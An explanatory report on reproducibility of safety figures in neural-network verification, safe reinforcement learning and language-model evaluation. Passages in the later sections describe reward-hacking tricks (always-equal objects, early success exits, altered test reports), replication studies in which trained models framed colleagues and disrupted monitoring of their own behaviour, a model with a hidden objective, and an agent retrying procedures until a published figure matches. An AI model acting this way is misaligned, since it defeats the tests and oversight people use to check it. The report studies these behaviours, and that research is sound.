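Neural network verifiers have competed in VNN-COMP every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, including some about networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and no answer scores zero. On a set of 1,080 problems about classifying sentences, the tool NeuralSAT solved 963 but gave 86 incorrect results, for a total of −3,270 points.

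Organisers of verification competitions usually do not know the right answers. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because a property might hold in the original range of inputs but fail just outside it.

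The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise other tools. Fixing the version makes the verdict reproducible, though Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that different software could give another verdict in borderline cases.

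Eight of the 13 tools in the main track produced incorrect results, 1,135 in total. This total is a poor measure of false proofs because it also includes missing and invalid counterexamples. Agate alone accounted for 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second and had none.

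The competition penalizes a false proof only if a tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 image-recognition problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a violation, so ACT received full marks. Its extra 77 answers may all be right, but the competition did not check them. Another tool, SobolBox, received credit for 204 proofs in the main track, although its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox searches for violations and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found stay within bounds.

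Problems with known answers give a stricter test. One set in the competition consists of networks converted from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas. A violation exists only if the formula is satisfiable, so the organisers know every answer in advance. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, had 14 incorrect results on these 100 problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead uses networks with counterexamples that standard search methods are unlikely to find. It revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In a 2026 version of this test, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one, its only incorrect result in the competition.

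Another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, covers systems that change continuously, including machines controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how the competition checks that results can be repeated. Each team submits its tool with scripts and a recipe for installing the software it needs. An automated system runs every tool on the same hardware and archives the results. These checks catch missing files and results that depend on one team's computer, but not an unsound method, which would produce the same false proof every time.

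In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to output their proofs that a property holds. A separate, much simpler program could then check each step, so readers would no longer have to trust the verifier.

### An error in a published proof about risk

A calculation can also be wrong because the theorem behind it is false. The best-known case in safe reinforcement learning concerns conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome of the worst fraction of episodes. Here, outcomes are rewards, so a higher CVaR is better.

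Finding the policy with the best CVaR is hard because the worst episodes are defined by their totals, while a program normally optimises one step at a time. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that adds the current risk level to the state. It builds on a correct formula for a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability pₛ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\zeta}\ \sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(s)$$

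Here ζₛ is the share of the worst episodes that pass through state s. The shares add up to 1, and no share can exceed pₛ/α. The minimum is taken over all shares that meet these conditions, and the shares that give the lowest average are those of the actual worst episodes.

To find the best policy, the program should calculate this minimum for each policy and then choose the policy with the highest minimum. Chow and colleagues' method reverses the order. It chooses the best action in every state for each division ζ, and then takes the minimum over ζ. This lets the policy adapt to each possible division of the worst episodes, although a real policy has to be fixed beforehand. The two orders give the same answer only if the problem has a saddle point, which the published proof assumed.

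*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this assumption can fail, using an example with a single decision. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the safe action gives 0, while the risky action gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The aim is to maximise the average reward over the worst half of episodes.

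| Share of the worst half from state 1 | Safe policy | Risky policy | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Minimum over all shares | 0 | −14 | 4 |

The safe policy has a true CVaR of 0 and the risky one has −14, so the best achievable value is 0. The reversed calculation takes the minimum of the last column and gives 4, which neither policy achieves. The two actions tie at the share where this minimum occurs, so the program could return the risky policy.

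Using a finer grid of risk levels does not remove this error, because 4 is the exact answer to a different problem from the intended one. Computers can store only a limited number of risk levels, and researchers had believed that a fine enough grid would make the result as accurate as they liked. The error also makes policies look safer than they are, since swapping the order can raise the reported value but never lower it.

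Several later papers had adopted or extended the method, and one had used it to plan the movements of automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed the problem because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. They also found that a similar published formula for another risk measure, entropic value at risk, is wrong even for a fixed policy. Methods that add the reward collected so far, rather than the risk level, to the state are unaffected.

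Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined policies whose actions depend on the running risk level, the kind that Chow and colleagues' method produces. They proved that the calculated value of such a policy can exceed its true CVaR but is never below it. They also found a task in which no single such policy is best at every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest. A team that used the 2015 method can check its figure by simulating the final policy and averaging the worst episodes. In the example above, this would give about 0 or −14 instead of 4.

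### Tasks built around a known answer

In most reinforcement learning benchmarks, nobody knows the best possible result, so a paper can show only that one method did better than another. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) propose choosing a policy and its expected cost from every state, V(s), and then constructing a task for which that policy is optimal and V(s) is correct. The researchers use this known solution only for evaluation and never give it to the learning program.

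Anyone can verify the answer by calculating the Bellman residual:

$$R(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

The residual is the cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, minus the claimed optimal cost. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the residual is zero for the action it chooses and zero or more for every other action.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and choose optimal costs of 10 in state A and 4 in state B. Suppose the optimal policy moves from A to B and then stays there. The move must cost 10 − 0.9 × 4 = 6.4, and each step in B must cost 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. Staying in A must cost at least 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 per step. Setting this cost to 3 gives a residual of 2. A learned policy that waits one step in A before moving costs 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, which is 2 above the optimum.

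A known optimum can expose errors in the evaluation as well as in the learned policy. If a team reports an average cost of 9 from state A, which is below the minimum possible, and sampling error cannot explain the difference, the team must have made a mistake or changed the task. On a benchmark whose optimum is unknown, the same figure might be mistaken for a new record.

Ouerdane and colleagues apply the approach to simulated robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors. Where they cannot check the residual by algebra, they calculate it at a recorded set of points and accept a small tolerance, so the guarantee is weaker between those points. In continuous-time tasks, the simulator must also divide time into steps, and the step size affects the result. They therefore recommend discrete-time tasks for measuring the distance from the optimum. The basic certificate covers a single discounted cost, so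 a paper that maximises reward under a separate limit on undiscounted episodic cost, as in Safety Gym, would need a different one.

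## Misbehaviour rates of language models trained with reinforcement learning

Companies use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve problems, write code and use search engines. The model is the policy, and each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. Safety figures depend on a judge's labels because no simulator detects dangerous answers. One such figure is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. Another is the reward-hacking rate, the share of attempts in which the model gets the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests report success.

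### From a training run to a score

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, asked whether teaching a model to use a search engine makes it less safe. They produced their figures in five stages:

1. They trained Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions, mainly rewarding correct final answers.
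2. They drew 1,170 harmful instructions from four public collections and used 871 of them in the main tests.
3. They generated answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Many other studies pick tokens at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0.
4. A judge model, Prometheus-2, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for refusal and for safety. It also scored the safety of each search query.
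5. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100 and averaged them.

Papers that use the same scoring rule can still report different figures. An average of 50 could mean that every query was moderately harmful, or that half were harmless and half were as harmful as possible. In one analysis, Yang and colleagues also counted the queries scoring at least 75, including those the judge rated "slightly harmful".

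### How judge error distorts a low rate

Let θ be the true share of answers that misbehave, a the share of these that the judge detects, and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$p=a\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)$$

If a judge detects 90% of misbehaving answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 1% has a measured rate of about 2.9% (0.9% + 1.98%). More than two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. The error also obscures improvement, because if better training halves the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%. With this judge, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17% and too low when it is above that.

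Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the formula for θ:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat f}{\hat a-\hat f}$$

To estimate a and f, people label a separate set of answers that the judge has also labelled. If n is the number of test answers, m₁ the number of hand-labelled answers that misbehave and m₀ the number that do not, the standard error is approximately

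$$\frac{1}{a-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2a(1-a)}{m_1}}$$

For a rare behaviour, the middle term usually dominates. With the same judge, 10,000 test answers, 1,000 hand-labelled harmless answers and 100 hand-labelled harmful ones, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 1% goes from zero to about 2%. If people had instead labelled 1,100 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been 0.30 points. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and this example does not meet them.

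Having people check every answer the judge flags is more efficient. Of the 10,000 test answers, the judge would flag about 288, of which 90 would be real misbehaviour. Checking them removes the false alarms and gives a rate of 0.9%, but still misses the ten cases the judge didn't flag.

Missed cases are a bigger problem with a weak judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. Such a judge could easily produce a measured rate of zero even when failures are common, and no correction can recover the true rate from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when a is close to f. If a judge flags 30% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, dividing by the difference of 0.1 multiplies any error in the measured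 rate by ten.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the test answers as on the hand-labelled ones. Reinforcement learning can break this assumption by changing how a model writes. For example, a judge that misclassifies gibberish as malicious will flag more answers as misbehaviour if training makes a model incoherent.

Yang and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of two people on 100 requests. The rank correlations were between 0.82 and 0.88, but the people consistently gave lower safety scores than the judge. A rank correlation doesn't show such a shift, because adding one point to every score doesn't change the ranking. It also doesn't provide the detection and false-alarm rates needed for the correction.

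The choice of judge matters even more if its verdicts serve as the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and scored them by running real tests. The best score was 0.900 when the reward also came from real tests. It fell to 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter judge predicted the test results, and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They used each judge in only one run, but the 17-point gap between the judges is unlikely to come from the seed alone.

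### The same model can give different answers

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. The rounding errors described earlier then shift the token probabilities slightly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too. Whether the model refuses may depend on one such choice near the start of the answer.

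*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models on the same harmful prompts with five seeds. At temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal with one seed and compliance with another. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% did. Noise in the judge's labels alone caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at temperature 0.

A model's overall misbehaviour rate can stay nearly the same between tests even when its answers to individual prompts change. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 harmful prompts, and it complies with 100 of them half the time and always refuses the rest. Its expected compliance rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between tests. But over five attempts, it would comply at least once with about 9.7% of the prompts. Papers therefore need to state whether they report the average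 failure rate across attempts or the share of prompts that fail at least once.

However, overall scores are not always steady. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages at temperature 0. It also describes software that fixes the order of calculation and gives identical output for any batch size. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that higher numerical precision also makes results more stable, even if only the arithmetic uses it and the stored weights do not. It adds that these shifts in probability affect random sampling too, so the problem still matters at higher temperatures. One way to report the effect, from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), is to run the same test under 12 hardware and software configurations and give the standard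 deviation of the scores.

Prompts can affect results much more than rounding does. On plain harmful requests, Yang and colleagues' Qwen models scored 91.8 for refusal before search training and 92.5 after it. When the researchers told the models to begin with a search, or started the answer with the marker that opens a search query, the safety of the search queries was up to 68.6% lower in the trained Qwen models than in the originals. With plain requests alone, the researchers would have found no sign of harm from the training.

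Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar reversal in a test of ability. A trained model beat its starting version by 16.7 points with greedy decoding, but lost to it by 23.6 points when both could reason at length before answering. Verma also found that a 512-token limit cut off some answers before the model had finished reasoning, which in a safety test could make a harmful answer look harmless.

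### How much training runs differ

The earlier figure of 99 runs per method to detect a two-point gain comes from Verma's estimate that the standard deviation between runs is five points. Each of Plesner and colleagues' runs took about 64 hours of processor time on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, comparing two methods with 99 runs each would take nearly 12,700 processor-hours.

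The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. With real tests as the reward, four of Plesner and colleagues' runs ended with a mean score of 0.884 and a standard deviation of 0.013. If that is the true spread, seven runs per method would be enough to detect a two-point difference. In six runs with some deliberately corrupted rewards, the standard deviation was 0.019, so 15 runs per method would be needed. The choice of checkpoint could matter more than the seed. A Llama model averaged 0.658 at its best checkpoints but 0.505 at its last ones.

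Verma found that storing weights in a 4-bit format reduced the standard deviation between runs by a factor of about three, cutting the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about six. This helps only if the claim is about models trained in that format. Verma had previously concluded from a single run that the format caused no loss of quality, but retracted that conclusion after applying the same statistical standard to it.

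These figures measure ability, but two studies of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of rewards, measured safety directly. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five models that differed only in their training seed had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Some of that variation came from randomness in sampling the answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds across several training methods and stages. The rate of unsafe answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 8 points. Two safety measures of the same model can therefore need different numbers of runs.

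### Different programs for generating and training

Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses two programs. A fast one, such as vLLM, generates the answers, and another, such as Megatron, calculates how to change the weights. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that rounding differences make them assign different probabilities to the same token. The model is therefore trained on answers from a slightly different policy. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traced the probabilities of one sentence through both programs and found such differences.

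Small differences in token probabilities can accumulate over a long answer. If one program gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other, the probability of a 1,000-token answer differs by a factor of 2.7. If the differences are random in direction, the answer's probability differs by only about 3%.

According to *FP8-RL* (2026), the mismatch can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. One common treatment is to apply importance weighting, as in off-policy evaluation, and cap extreme weights. Another, from Qi and colleagues, is to use the FP16 number format in both programs instead of BF16, which rounds more coarsely.

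*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is just a fixed numerical error. Its method lowers the learning rate when answers suddenly become longer, which stabilised training and reduced the mismatch. A fixed rounding error would not shrink when the learning rate falls. The two explanations are compatible if rounding starts the mismatch and large updates amplify it. A team that copies the training program but uses another generation program or learning-rate schedule could therefore get a different model.

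### Sixteen configurations with one run each

Yang and colleagues trained 16 configurations, combining four models, two training algorithms and two search systems, with one seed for each. They argue that consistent results across all 16 serve as replication. They also say that the effects are large and that greedy decoding removes sampling noise from each checkpoint's score.

The argument is strong for the direction of the effect. If training were equally likely to raise or lower safety in each configuration, and the results were independent, the chance of 16 declines would be 1 in 65,536. But the configurations share training questions, test prompts and a judge, and each original model is the baseline for four of them. If only the four models count as independent, the chance is 1 in 16. The size of the declines then matters more than their number, because a decline of tens of points is hard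 to attribute to the seed if runs differ by around five points.

The consistent decline across the 16 runs does not establish how large the effect is in any one configuration, because each configuration was run only once. It also does not rule out exceptions, since even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence bound would allow up to 17% of runs to show no decline.

Comparisons between configurations are weaker still. Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm GRPO reduced search safety more than PPO did, but the GRPO runs allowed four searches per answer and the PPO runs two, and their learning rates also differed. Repeating the comparison across models does not remove these differences. The claim about exact readings is also doubtful, given how often answers changed at temperature 0 in *The Instability of Safety*, and half of the configurations used live Google results, which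 change over time.

One run per configuration is a reasonable way to test whether a large effect is widespread, but a poor way to explain exceptions when results are mixed. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models learned to exploit two judge biases on both datasets, but did not learn to exploit a third bias on one dataset or a fourth on the other. With one run per combination of bias and dataset, readers could not tell whether the dataset or the seed made the difference. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reward-hacking rates also varied substantially between model families after identical training.

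### Attempts to replicate an Anthropic result

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's training process in which cheating was possible. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this spread from narrow to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

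Two outside teams have tested whether the result holds for open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute, followed the original design closely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, changed more of it. Both studies count as replications in this report because they used new models and new code.

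| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS (120B) |
| Training tasks | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Programming-contest problems | Varied, mostly software engineering |
| Ways to cheat | Three | Same three | Many |
| How models learned of them | Prompts or invented documents | Prompts or invented documents | Trial and error |
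| Misalignment tests | Six | Same six, with changed grading | Same six and several others |
| Misalignment | Strong in all tests | In some tests and runs | Almost none |

The models could cheat by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report. When the prompt described these tricks and told the model not to use them, all four of Golechha and colleagues' models still learned to cheat under most settings. In other runs, the models learned about the tricks from roughly 70,000 invented documents before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

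The main finding about cheating therefore agreed with Anthropic's, but the spread to other misbehaviour was inconsistent. Most of it appeared in two tests, in which the model could frame a colleague or disrupt the monitoring of its own behaviour. The table shows two runs of each Olmo model after training on the documents:

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
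|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The averages look fairly stable, but the rates on individual tests vary more between runs. If each rate comes from about 100 answers, the gap between 65% and 39% is nearly four standard errors, so the two runs probably produced models that behave differently. For the 32B model, the average barely changed because one rate rose while the other fell. In the first 7B run, one test accounts for 84% of the total score, so leaving it out would reduce the average from 12.8% to 2.4%.

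The invented documents alone increased misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, before any reinforcement learning, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had found no such increase. Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even in control runs where cheating was impossible, which makes it less certain that cheating caused its high misalignment scores.

The two studies' exact rates are not comparable because Golechha and colleagues changed the grading. The original judge had counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misalignment in open models. The researchers also tried harder tasks, more exploration and different prompts to get more misalignment. Their rates come from settings selected this way, so a typical training run might give lower ones.

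Yudelson and Ivanov's models also learned to cheat, and cheated more often on some new tasks. Yet they scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. The two outside studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. They share only one model, GPT-OSS 120B, and its misalignment also barely increased in Golechha and colleagues' runs with prompts. The highest rates came from the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train.

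Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations for their result. The models might resist misalignment, although both became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Documents about cheating might be necessary for misalignment, although Anthropic also found it when using only prompts. Varied tricks might teach a model specific skills instead of a general disposition, or the training might have been too weak. The starting model clearly affects cheating itself. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, after fine-tuning on some exploits, Qwen models used new exploits more often only when asked to cheat, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

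### What outsiders cannot check

Neither outside team had Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks, so neither could reproduce the original rates. Each missing item rules out a different check:

| Withheld | Check that outsiders cannot do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Repeat the published tests on the same model |
| Training tasks and code | Retrain the model and measure variation between runs |
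| Test prompts and answers | Apply another judge or estimate the original judge's errors |

Because the model, the tasks, the training software and the judge were all withheld, a different result could come from any of them. The replications show that reward hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment, but not whether it did in Anthropic's models.

Developers withhold material for commercial, safety and practical reasons. Yudelson and Ivanov describe Anthropic's training tasks as proprietary, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to protect tasks it uses to train its products. Yudelson and Ivanov released their own trained models but share their full task code only on request. Their tasks were designed to encourage cheating, and they fear that AI companies might train on public tasks without filtering them properly. Golechha and colleagues published models, tasks, data and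 settings, but left out the training code because it depends on internal infrastructure. Yang and colleagues shortened the harmful outputs they printed, to avoid giving readers usable instructions.

A developer can also keep an experiment's original model private and build an open version. Anthropic had tested whether teams of investigators could discover the hidden objective of a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a model with the same kind of hidden objective, and its training data, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Outsiders can use this model to test detection methods and reproduce each other's figures, but they still cannot check the figures for the original model.

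## Checklists, code release and what a paper must report

Researchers found many of the problems described in earlier sections by reading released code or comparing several sets of runs. Most readers have only the paper and depend on what it reports. Machine learning conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists and code-release policies, which have made papers more complete but leave out much of what a numerical safety result depends on.

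### What NeurIPS asks of authors

In 2018, the reinforcement learning researcher Joelle Pineau published a reproducibility checklist for machine learning, based partly on one the journal *Nature* uses for the life sciences. Eleven of its 17 items concern experiments. They include the range of settings the authors tried, the number of evaluation runs, an explanation of any excluded data, and a definition of each measure and error bar. In 2019, NeurIPS made the checklist part of its submission process and adopted a policy encouraging authors to release code.

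The policy expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the deadline for final versions. According to Pineau and colleagues, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and reviewers reported seeing code for 71.5% of those papers. About 75% of accepted papers included code with their final versions, up from 50% the year before, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*.

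Reviewers often did not look at a paper's code when it was available. In a survey after the 2019 reviews, reviewers reported that a paper came with code in 5,298 responses, that they had looked at the code in 2,255, and that it had helped in 1,315. Papers with code received higher review scores, but this may be because more careful teams are more likely to release code.

The current NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences. According to the instructions, reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026), NeurIPS will reject any paper without the checklist, but a "No" is generally not a reason for rejection. In the same instructions, "N/A" means either that the question does not apply or that the information is not available.

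The guidelines on error bars are detailed. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. But the checklist has to suit every kind of machine learning paper, so it has no questions about the cost limit, how the checkpoint was chosen or how a policy selects actions in tests. It also has no separate question about excluded data, although Pineau's list had one. The nearest equivalent is in the guidelines on computing resources, which say that authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed ones.

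### Specific and formulaic answers

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that blocks unsafe actions while an agent learns. In answer to the checklist question about error bars, they said they had repeated every experiment with ten seeds and that the shaded regions in their figures are 99% confidence intervals, calculated across seeds with a normal approximation.

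That is enough detail to check the intervals. A normal approximation puts the ends of a 99% interval 2.58 standard errors from the mean, but with ten runs the t-distribution requires 3.25, so the intervals should be about 26% wider. If results are normally distributed, the published intervals would contain the true mean about 97% of the time. The difference matters little here, because the paper reports about a hundred times fewer failures for its method than for established ones.

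Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained agents to obey written rules, such as a limit on how often they may step on lava. They answered "N/A" to the checklist question about error bars and explained: "We follow the same style of machine learning papers to report the results." The question applied, since they had run experiments. For example, they reported that their full model had 2.22% fewer constraint violations on average in a test of its components. Without error bars, a reader cannot tell whether this difference is larger than the variation between training runs.

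The same authors answered "Yes" when asked whether they had specified all the training details, but they give two different discount factors for cost, and readers can't tell from that answer which to use. The main text defines the constraint in terms of discounted cost, with the same discount factor as the reward. The settings table in the supplement gives a discount factor of 0.99 for reward and 1.0 for cost, meaning no discounting of cost. An agent with a cost of 1 at every step of a 200-step episode would have a total cost of 200 by the settings table and about 87 by the main text with a factor of 0.99.

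Pineau's checklist did not prevent such gaps even in a paper that Pineau co-wrote. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) answered "NA" to the checklist item on excluded data. Elsewhere in the appendix, they explain that they ran their robot experiments with and without a recovery step and kept the better version. They also trained against both the full cost limit and 80% of it, and kept the better version. On one task, the reduced limit worked better, so a method judged against a limit of 50 was trained against 40. They disclosed all this, but a reader who relied on the checklist would not know that the figures show selected results.

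Their answers about error bars also conflict. One gives the standard error "in all cases", while the next describes the shaded regions as 80% confidence intervals, which are about 28% wider than bars of ±1 standard error under a normal approximation.

They define the measure much better. They plotted undiscounted return and cost every 1,000 episodes and smoothed the curves with a weight of 0.7. With such smoothing, each plotted value is roughly 70% of the previous plotted value plus 30% of the new measurement. If cost has been steady at the limit and then jumps to 10 above it, the curve rises by only 3. A replication without smoothing could therefore appear to break the limit more often and by more, even if the agents behave identically.

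Some papers have a reproducibility statement instead of a checklist. The statement in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) mainly lists the sections that contain the experimental details. According to those sections, the results are averages over the last 50 training episodes and over five runs, with standard deviations across seeds.

The published figures do not fit this description. On one task, constrained policy optimisation has a cost of 0.98 ± 6.63. Costs cannot be negative, so the standard deviation of five costs can be at most √5, or about 2.2, times their mean. The reported figure is nearly seven times the mean. The ± figures must therefore describe a larger set of numbers, such as results from many episodes or stages of training. This does not undermine the paper's main claims, but a reader who used these figures to calculate the uncertainty between runs would get the wrong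 answer.

A precise description can be short. In a few paragraphs, Tetteh and Fleming state that their policies acted without randomness in the main tests, and they give the number of test episodes, the test seeds and the formulas for both failure rates. They also explain that they resample episodes to compute intervals for a run's mean cost, and whole runs to compute intervals for the difference between two methods. Their training cost is an average over the last 100 completed episodes, while Wagner and colleagues average over the last 50, so the two papers use the same term for different measures.

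### Whether checklists improve reproduction

Before checklists became common, papers left out much of the information needed to reproduce their results. Gundersen and Kjensmo surveyed 400 papers from two leading AI conferences and found that none documented all of it, and a typical paper documented only 20% to 30% (cited in Keita and Homan, 2026, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*).

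Mandatory checklists lead authors to report more. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) cites a review of 943 biomedical articles, in which mandatory checklists increased the inclusion of the main methodological information by 65%. But more complete reporting does not necessarily make the results reproducible. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that most studies of checklists measure the quality of reporting, not whether anyone could reproduce the results.

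The evidence on code is less encouraging. Keita and Homan describe a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those ran successfully, or about 18% of all the papers. The conferences had introduced committees to check these materials, but this did not significantly increase, in the statistical sense, how many papers supplied them or how many worked.

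Another result suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem. Pineau and colleagues cite Raff, who tried to replicate 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5% of them. He succeeded with 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trust their results may be more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates the effect of their help. Still, if their help explains even part of the gap, many papers lacked details that their authors could have supplied.

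Language models can help find details missing from papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a model compared authors' checklist answers with their papers. Keita and Homan object that such an assistant can check whether a paper reports error bars, but not whether the error bars come from real runs.

An AI agent that installs and runs the published code can test more than this, and it saves the researcher's time, which is often the main thing a small reproduction requires. But the agent still has to guess whatever the paper leaves out. If a paper does not specify the checkpoint, the discounting or the use of random actions, and each has two plausible options, the same code can produce eight different figures. An agent that knows the published figure could try all eight and report success when one matches.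 A fairer test would hide the figure until the agent has committed to a procedure.

### The record, in the order of the calculation

A safety figure needs a more specific record than the general checklists require. Each of the following 13 items would have exposed, or helped to explain, a problem described in an earlier section:

1. **The event that counts as unsafe.** A simulation of electric cars counted each rejected car once per second instead of once in total.
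2. **The formula, discount factor and episode length.** Several papers define safety by discounted cost but measure undiscounted cost.
3. **The cost limit in training and in tests, and whether a cost equal to it passes.** When Spoor and colleagues changed the limit, a different training method often came out ahead.
4. **The environment's version and how it sets up each episode.** Tetteh and Fleming's driving tests appeared to use new roads but actually used roads from training.
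5. **The training and test seeds, and whether the simulator obeys them.** Bullet Safety-Gym ignores the seed when it chooses starting positions.
6. **How the policy selects actions in tests, including any safety filter.** Yun and colleagues' flying robot was safe in every episode with its filter and in none without it.
7. **The rule for choosing a checkpoint.** A Llama model scored much higher at its best checkpoints than at its last ones.
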